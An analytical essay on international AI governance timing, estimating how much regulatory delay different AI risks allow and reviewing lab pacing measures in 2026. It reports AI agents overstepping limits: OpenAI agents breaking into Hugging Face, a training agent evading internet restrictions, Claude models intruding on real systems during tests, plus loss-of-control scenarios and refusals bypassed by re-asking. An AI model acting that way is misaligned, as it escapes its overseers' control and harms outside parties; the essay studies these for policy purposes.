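*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a disaster. It attributes the deadlock to countries' interests, which better summits cannot change. The United States can regulate its own companies, so a treaty offers it little. China will not let outsiders examine confidential models. Most other countries want access to AI more than they want limits on it. A disaster would give governments more to lose by doing nothing and make it harder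 for any one government or ministry to block action, but only until attention faded.

The paper examines three crises, including the 2008 financial crisis. That crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it was spreading, and institutions with emergency powers already existed. One resulting reform is a scoring system for the world's largest banks. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. A capability threshold for AI models could work similarly if the tests were reliable enough.

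The second case is WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017 that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It changed how Britain handles cyberattacks but led to little international governance, because no international body was responsible for such attacks. The third case is COVID-19, which the researchers treat as a failure. They chose the cases for variety, so the paper cannot show how likely a crisis is to produce a treaty.

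The researchers recommend preparing now. Governments should agree on red lines and draft treaties with a fixed core of duties and optional parts that negotiators can choose to fit whatever has happened. National AI safety institutes should have formal roles in a crisis and the money to carry them out, and developers should build ways to shut models down. Officials should also set up back-channels and rehearse crises together.

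One precedent offered for a treaty in waiting, drafted before governments are ready to agree, is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, to the Montreal Protocol. A full draft was ready years before governments agreed, but Birmpili's account suggests that it did little to speed agreement. Two island states made the first proposal in 2009. The parties then spent six years on discussion and one on formal negotiation, settling technical disputes before they turned to the wording. A finished draft can save months, but only once governments already want a deal.

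### The case against building institutions early

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks it is nearly impossible to create institutions or treaties before advanced AI arrives, and that researchers should mostly stop designing them. His argument is partly about incentives, where it resembles Chatham House's, and partly about timing. He expects governments' understanding of AI to change several times during any long negotiation, upsetting earlier bargains each time. If talks began with deepfakes and copyright and ended with military advantage, heads of government would have little reason to honour concessions junior officials had made. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as product regulation and almost failed when AI attracted political attention partway through.

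Leicht uses the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a model for how limits come about. The naval arms race continued for years after the First World War even though it was costly for everyone. In Leicht's account, it stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy then agreed after only twelve weeks of talks to cap the total tonnage of their battleships.

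The Washington Naval Treaty supports the claim that interests have to change first. It also shows the value of preparation, because the American delegation opened the conference with a detailed plan that named the ships to be scrapped. But it is a poor match for AI, because rivals could count battleships and nobody could copy one for free. The treaty also left the number of cruisers unlimited, so the powers competed in those instead, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. The treaty doesn't fit Chatham House's argument well either, since the cost of the naval race prompted it rather than a disaster.

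Leicht supports some preparation. The essay calls for narrow proposals that leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting, and for more knowledge of AI in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. Leicht and Chatham House both want texts ready in advance, but Chatham House also wants governments to strengthen institutions.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, partly support Leicht. They point out that a central body is slow to create and may not adapt afterwards, and warn that locking in a bad structure could be worse than having many overlapping bodies. They also note that agreement on new technologies is harder when a few states have much more at stake than others, which is true of AI.

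The fast cases count against Leicht here. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, when nuclear power stations were only a few years old. They didn't design it to produce an accident convention, but when they negotiated one in 1986, it supplied technical staff, a meeting place and members who already knew the procedures. The Financial Stability Forum served much the same purpose in 2008. Leicht's timing problem affects such bodies less than detailed treaties, because they can start work before governments agree on any limits.

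### Why waiting for a crisis is risky

Governments struggled to work together on COVID-19 despite its scale and urgency. Official counts put the deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. Governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization (WHO) could not compel them to cooperate. States adopted the Pandemic Agreement more than five years after the WHO declared an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues add that its provisions on sharing vaccines and on funding are non-binding or missing.

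An AI disaster could easily go the same way. If a cyberattack used an open-weight model, investigators might struggle to identify the attacker, and the United States and China could each blame the other. Chatham House's conditions for a productive crisis include clear causes and equal harm to all the major powers, and nobody can arrange either in advance.

Rules that governments write in a hurry can also be bad or short-lived. Leicht gives the Treaty of Versailles as an example of bad rules, because leaders set aside expert advice to punish Germany. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was short-lived. It was narrow and had the support of the United States, China and Russia, but the United States left it three years later.

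The most serious objection is that some harms allow no second attempt. Let $T$ be the date of the crisis and $D$ the time governments then take to bring a rule into effect. The governance lag becomes

$$R - C = (T - C) + D.$$

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability for a year before somebody uses it to cause a disaster. Even if governments then agreed on a rule within six months, as they did after Chernobyl, it would come 18 months after the ability appeared and six months after the disaster. The Chernobyl accident convention could help only people threatened by later accidents. Relying on a crisis to prompt rules therefore makes sense only for risks that are likely to cause a smaller accident before a larger one.

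AI may have had one such accident already. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about two months, the UN's scientific panel had published a brief on AI agents, the Security Council had met on AI safety, and the United States and China had announced their incident channel. None of these quick steps placed binding requirements on AI developers. The break-in may also have had little to do with the channel, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start talks on AI.

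### Which conditions AI meets today

The table sets the advantages of the fast cases against frontier AI in December 2026.

| Advantage | Where it helped | Frontier AI now |
|---|---|---|
| A draft to start from | Nuclear accidents, test ban | Governments have no shared draft of a limit on frontier models |
| A standing body | Nuclear accidents, bank rules | The UN's panel can report and its Dialogue can discuss, but neither can adopt rules |
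| Monitoring | Test ban | Governments can see large data centres but not what they are training |
| A profitable substitute | Ozone | None for a limit on capability |
| A few decisive parties | Test ban, ozone | The United States and China |
| Harm that all major powers feel | Bank rules | Not yet |
| A modest first duty | Nuclear accidents, ozone | Possible for incident reporting |

AI clearly has only a few decisive parties. Two governments can agree on a text faster than 190 can, but either one can also block it. In 1963, both superpowers wanted to end nuclear fallout and lower the risk of war, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty let them keep developing weapons through underground tests. A limit on frontier AI training offers no comparable alternative. DuPont could sell new chemicals in place of CFCs, but a company that agreed not to train a more capable model would have no equivalent substitute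 to sell.

A duty to report serious AI incidents is much closer to the 1986 convention than a limit on training is. It would not restrict what companies build, it would be useful without inspectors, and it could start with two or three countries. The OECD published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common reporting format in 2025, which could serve as groundwork, as the IAEA's 1985 guidelines did after Chernobyl. China is not an OECD member, so it would have to accept those definitions or negotiate others. The 1986 convention also requires each country to name a contact point available around the clock, and the US–China channel could adopt the same rule. If the two governments agreed on what to report, a short text that took effect on signature could be in force within months of the next serious incident. A limit on training has almost none of these advantages, so the convention's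 six months from Chernobyl to entry into force is a poor guide to how soon such a limit could take effect.

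## How much delay each kind of risk allows

Whether a delay of months or years is too long depends on the harm, so each kind of risk needs its own tolerable lag $L$.

Two times determine $L$. Let $H$ be the time from the first model with a dangerous capability to the point where the harm becomes hard to reverse. Let $b$ be the time a rule needs to change behaviour after it takes effect, for example while companies build safeguards. Then

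$$L = H - b.$$

In the earlier example of a virus-making model, the tolerable lag was 12 months, assuming that developers would comply on the day the treaty entered into force. If they needed three months to add safeguards, the tolerable lag would be nine months.

The size of $b$ depends on the level of governance. A voluntary commitment counts as taking effect only when companies keep it, so its $b$ is zero. A law or treaty can be in force long before anyone acts on it. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, for example, applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. If $b$ is longer than $H$, the tolerable lag is negative, and the rule has to take effect before the capability exists.

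### Misuse as capabilities spread

A terrorist group might use a model to help make a biological weapon. The time available to prevent this kind of misuse runs from when outsiders can first use a model with the dangerous ability to when an open-weight model has the same ability. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's parameters. A model's refusals are a weak substitute for these controls. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

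$H$ is therefore roughly the open-weight lag, the time the best open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one. Epoch AI estimates that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Most estimates of the lag in hacking ability are longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports one such estimate by Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks.

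| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

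The four-month figure may be too low. Epoch also reports that open-weight models trail by an average of 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026, a level that closed models had first passed five months earlier. The error bars on these scores are several points wide, so the lag depends on how near-ties are counted. Four to seven months is a safer range.

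None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. The lag for laboratory skills could be longer or shorter.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She doubts that governments can restrict a capability permanently, because the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good laptop within a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, so inspectors eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

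Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying the capability earlier. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make them.

Governments could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made a similar case for adaptation as a complement to limits on the models themselves. A rule on DNA orders keeps working after a dangerous model has spread, as long as attackers still have to buy the DNA. Governments therefore have longer than the open-weight lag to adopt such a rule, though nobody can say how much longer.

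If companies need one to three months to comply, a rule on the models has a tolerable lag of about one to six months. Companies can make commitments that quickly, but a treaty would have to be in place before the capability appears. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so a useful commitment would have to include them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of closed models does not appear to cover open ones.

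### Cyberattacks and the defenders' head start

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws. When a developer has a model that is much better at this than earlier ones, it can give defenders a head start by sharing it with them. That head start lasts until attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards.

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026 by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, the head start would have ended between early October and early November, counting from the announcement on 7 April. It may have lasted longer, because AISI cautions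 that its figures do not show whether open-weight models will match these particular jumps.

Defenders did not make full use of the time. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a fix rate of about 4%, although the ledger may omit some repairs. Finding flaws has become quick, so repair time now makes up most of $b$.

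Security fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. For a flaw like this, the defenders' head start lasts only as long as the wait for the update.

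Some defenders are much slower than browser makers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in that July.

So far, there is little sign of wider harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and infrastructure.

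Defenders face a harder problem with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December 2026. The companies said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected, and both companies plan to switch to them by mid-2027. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

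If open-weight models could find the same weaknesses six to seven months after the announcement, attackers would have them in June or July 2027, about when the two companies finish switching. Most organisations will take longer; in 2022, the White House set 2035 as the target for federal systems. The open-weight lag may be a poor guide, since it is measured between released models and these two are unreleased. But two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third could as well.

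Some of the harm may already be beyond repair. If the weaknesses affect the algorithms that computers use to agree on secret keys, an attacker who recorded encrypted messages years ago could read them later, whatever their owners do now. The tolerable lag for those messages is negative, because they needed protection before they were recorded.

Only company-level governance, through staged release, has kept up with this risk as it developed. The post-quantum standards help because they already existed. The US standards agency started work on them in 2016 to protect against quantum computers, and published the first in 2024.

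### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. The time available to respond starts when a model inside the company first becomes able to evade monitoring or copy itself elsewhere, possibly during training. That time could end almost immediately, because the system that first has the ability may also be the first to use it, whereas misuse requires somebody to get hold of a model and plan an attack. If $H$ is zero, then $L = -b$, so a rule that takes a year to change how companies test and contain their models would have to take effect a year before the first such model.

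The estimate that $H$ is zero applies only to irreversible threats, and nobody knows whether it is correct. Models might fail in small, visible ways first, which would give people time to react. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and concludes that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from either.

An outside review gives that judgement limited support. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out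 misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right about the reason, the safety margin shrinks with each more capable model, and nobody has a reliable way to tell when it is gone.

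Even a developer can be slow to notice what its own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not discover one January 2026 break-in until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant records. A second search started from 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

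These incidents were not a loss of control, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But a rule that relied on companies to report what they noticed would have started about seven months late in the January case.

Of the five levels, only commitments on internal testing and containment could be ready soon, because a few companies can adopt them without waiting for governments. A verified treaty would help only if it were working before the capability appeared. Adaptation buffers probably wouldn't help much. Toner excludes loss of control from the idea because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

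### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they came to do most of it, each generation could speed up the development of the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This would leave less time to deal with every other kind of risk.

Suppose that the harm becomes hard to reverse once the frontier has risen $\Delta$ points above the first dangerous model on Epoch's index, and that the frontier rises $v$ points a year. Then

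$$L = \frac{\Delta}{v} - b.$$

The table uses $\Delta = 14$ and $b$ = 3 months, both chosen for illustration.

| Pace of progress | $H$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (Epoch's trend) | 12 months | 9 months |
| 28 points a year | 6 months | 3 months |
| 56 points a year | 3 months | 0 months |

Doubling the pace halves $H$ but cuts $L$ by two thirds, because companies and regulators still need the same three months to act. Regulators could use AI to work faster too, but legal deadlines, consultations and votes would not speed up on their own.

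It is hard to say when this clock starts, and it may already be running. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), evaluators with access to extensive private data agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even well-informed evaluators can therefore be unsure whether $C$ has passed. This is not evidence of imminent harm, because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

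Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more sceptical in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and on tasks whose results a computer can check, where it has improved rapidly. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which would give forecasters a useful warning sign.

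*The closing window for AI governance*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that AI-accelerated research could make rules obsolete within months of taking effect. The warning is based on the think tank's own scenarios, with no estimate of how likely it is. If rules did become obsolete that quickly, even the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, which took about eight months in 1990, would be too slow. A company commitment to report how much of its research AI is doing would suit this risk better, especially if it covered models before release.

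### Slow social harms and concentration of power

Harms such as job losses, dependence on chatbots and the decline of trustworthy information develop through widespread use. The time for governing them starts when many people adopt a product, often long after the capability first exists. It ends when workplaces, schools or markets have reorganised around the product so thoroughly that changing course is very difficult, as in the Collingridge dilemma. This reorganisation usually takes years, so even a standard that takes three and a half years, or a treaty that takes five, could arrive in time.

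It is hard to know which harms to regulate. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, an essay from September 2025, AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Regulators have years to act on such harms, but they may spend the first few on the wrong problem.

Power also tends to concentrate slowly, as a few companies gain control of chips, data centres and models, but someone could then seize it suddenly. The Centre for Future Generations points out that many people in a human army or civil service can refuse an order, while an AI workforce could be designed to be loyal to one person. Such a workforce could make a coup possible even in an established democracy. After a coup, the people the rules were meant to restrain would decide whether to enforce them.

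Domestic law matters more than treaties for preventing a coup because it governs who commands the armed forces. International rules could help reduce the concentration of power between countries, for example by widening access to computing power. The EU's AI Act does little about either because, as the Centre notes, defence and power concentration fall largely outside its scope.

### Does slow adoption leave decades?

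Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most forecasts overemphasize capabilities. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades.

They divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens only when law firms use the tool widely.

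Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factories had to redesign their buildings and working methods. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because their mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access to AI from its use. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably apply the same distinction to Guterres's claim that AI reached a billion people in two years.

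If, as they argue, AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, what happens in a laboratory matters less and governments have more time. For harms that depend on adoption, $H$ could be decades, and slow treaties would be enough.

But the argument doesn't cover misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational change. They also accept that restricting access gains only a few months, because open-weight models follow closely. They disagree with supporters of tight controls about how to use those months. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, and screening of DNA orders. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

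On loss of control, they believe people can keep AI systems in check without scientific breakthroughs and without first working out how to give the systems the right goals. This is harder to accept after METR, in its review, credited the models' limited capabilities more than the company's precautions. But it hasn't been refuted, since no system has irreversibly escaped control.

Critics have attacked the view from several directions:

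- AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion, speed limits on progress and control without alignment. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly.
- Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, he thinks AI is abnormal because even its developers do not know what risks will emerge.
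- *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, objects that change can be slow and still differ in kind from anything before it.
- *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word itself, if the authors expect AI to replace people in much of their work within a few decades.

The last two objections would barely change the tolerable lag, since they accept a slow pace, but the AI Futures Project's objection would change it more. The Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about recursive self-improvement, which they think cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the laboratory. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) similarly defends the framework only until a discontinuity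 of this kind.

One of their predictions can already be checked. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. In a separate Metaculus comparison, published by Ben Wilson in December, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied on questions from May to August, so the prediction still holds for teams, but only narrowly. A year before the spring 2026 round, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

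Forecasters can ask whether a harm depends on ordinary organisations adopting AI first. Social harms do, so they will probably develop slowly. Cyberattacks do not, and neither does AI research, since AI companies are among the first to adopt their own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, which is a good reason to model slow and fast change as two scenarios instead of averaging them.

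### The cost of acting too early

If tolerable lags are short or negative, the obvious answer is to write rules in advance, but an early rule can target the wrong thing. Anthropic's August report describes changes since its previous report to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A treaty that had copied the earlier thresholds would bind governments to definitions that Anthropic had already replaced.

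Early rules can also prevent better ones later. The Centre for Future Generations calls for urgent action but worries that the AI Act was premature and may lock European institutions into an approach that doesn't match how AI develops. It also expects the Act to be difficult to amend.

A poorly targeted rule can itself do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that lasting limits on AI models would require licensing developers and controlling published research, and would grow stricter as the technology became cheaper.

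These drawbacks are smallest for rules that don't depend on the details of a model. Screening DNA orders also helps against attackers who don't use AI, and the post-quantum standards turned out to protect against a threat their designers hadn't considered. Fixed capability thresholds are the most likely to miss their target, so they need to be easy to change.

The ranges below are judgements that assume $b$ is one to three months for companies that already have safeguards, and up to a year for changes in how companies test and contain models. Confidence refers to the range, not to how likely the harm is.

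| Risk | Tolerable lag | Confidence | What could arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse as capabilities spread | 1 to 6 months for rules on models, longer for rules on materials | Medium for models, low for materials | Company commitments, or DNA-screening standards written in advance |
| Cyberattack | 1 to 6 months for large software makers, negative for slow organisations such as hospitals | Medium | Staged release, and standards that already exist |
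| Loss of control | −12 to 0 months if the harm is sudden, several months if it is gradual | Low | Commitments on internal testing and containment |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 0 to 9 months, shrinking as progress quickens | Low | Company reporting on internal use |
| Slow social harms | 3 to 10 years | Medium | Technical standards and treaties |
| Concentration of power | 1 to 10 years, but close to zero for a coup | Low | Domestic law first, then treaties |

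## Slowing AI development to give rules more time

Governments that cannot write rules faster can still gain time if developers reach dangerous capabilities later. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls this pacing and defines it as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears, in one country or worldwide.

Slower progress helps rules in two ways. It postpones $C$, and it lengthens the tolerable lag. Suppose the frontier is $g$ points below a dangerous threshold on Epoch's index, the harm becomes hard to reverse $\Delta$ points above the threshold, and the frontier rises $v$ points a year. Counting from today, the latest date on which a rule can take effect and still be in time is

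$$C + L = \frac{g + \Delta}{v} - b.$$

If $g$ and $\Delta$ are both 14 points and companies need three months to comply, governments have 21 months at Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, and 45 months at half that pace. A single six-week halt adds at most six weeks.

### What the companies did in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They noted that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

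OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, according to Axios. In a broader pause, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes new controls. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

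In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that slowing AI development was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). On 12 September he argued the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

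In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The main reasons were better security and alignment, and no incident prompted the delay, according to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation.

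On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

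### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from the Project's model of how AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. The modellers add a restriction to the simulation and measure how much later AI reaches certain milestones. They report the median because many of the inputs are uncertain and the results vary widely.

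The delay is short because only pretraining stops. Researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods, so a run that starts in January can presumably use discoveries that a November run would have missed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even if the model is badly wrong about the importance of pretraining, the delay is unlikely to be much longer than six weeks.

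| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same milestones |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year |

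A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimates depend on the Project's assumptions, so they are not an independent check.

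The median treaty in the earlier comparison took 2.7 years from the opening of talks to an agreed text. A delay of two or three days is about one four-hundredth of that. The longest waiting period in the table would delay the automation of white-collar work by five months, long enough to develop a company code but not an ISO standard, which takes more than three years. Only the cap on computing power would give diplomats roughly the time they need.

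Larsen and Dean (2026) designed that cap for the AI Futures Project in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips and classify it as capabilities research or something else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Under a 15% cap, most of that would move to serving customers and safety work.

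Nearly any other limit on research would need similar disclosures, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat their basic audit, but they think extra checks could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%.

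*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by elifland and romeo, rates caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods and says combining them would be ideal. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

### What a shared limit would measure

A limit on capability needs a measure that companies can apply before a model is finished. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next word fragment in a text it has not seen:

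$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

$N$ is the number of fragments in the test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a plan by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. The article also gives OpenAI's figures for loss on internal code that it kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

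Perplexity has advantages for regulators. A developer can calculate it long before release, so it could shorten the observational lag. It also doesn't depend on finding tasks that are hard enough to test the best models, which has become a serious problem for METR's time horizon.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. He objected that companies' scores cannot be compared because each company tests on its own private code. An outside evaluator could probably fix this by keeping a secret test for every company. His other objection is harder to answer, because GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI produced that gap after pretraining. If the index has roughly the same units as Epoch's, the gap equals more than a year of progress at the current trend. A limit on perplexity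 alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

Because of this objection, perplexity can't be the only measure, but it could still serve as an early warning. A workable limit would combine it with tests of the finished model and a record of the computing power used after pretraining.

### Competitors and antitrust law

A delay at one company postpones $C$ only if that company would have crossed the threshold first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models score about the same on Epoch's index, so if Anthropic stopped for a year and OpenAI did not, $C$ might hardly change.

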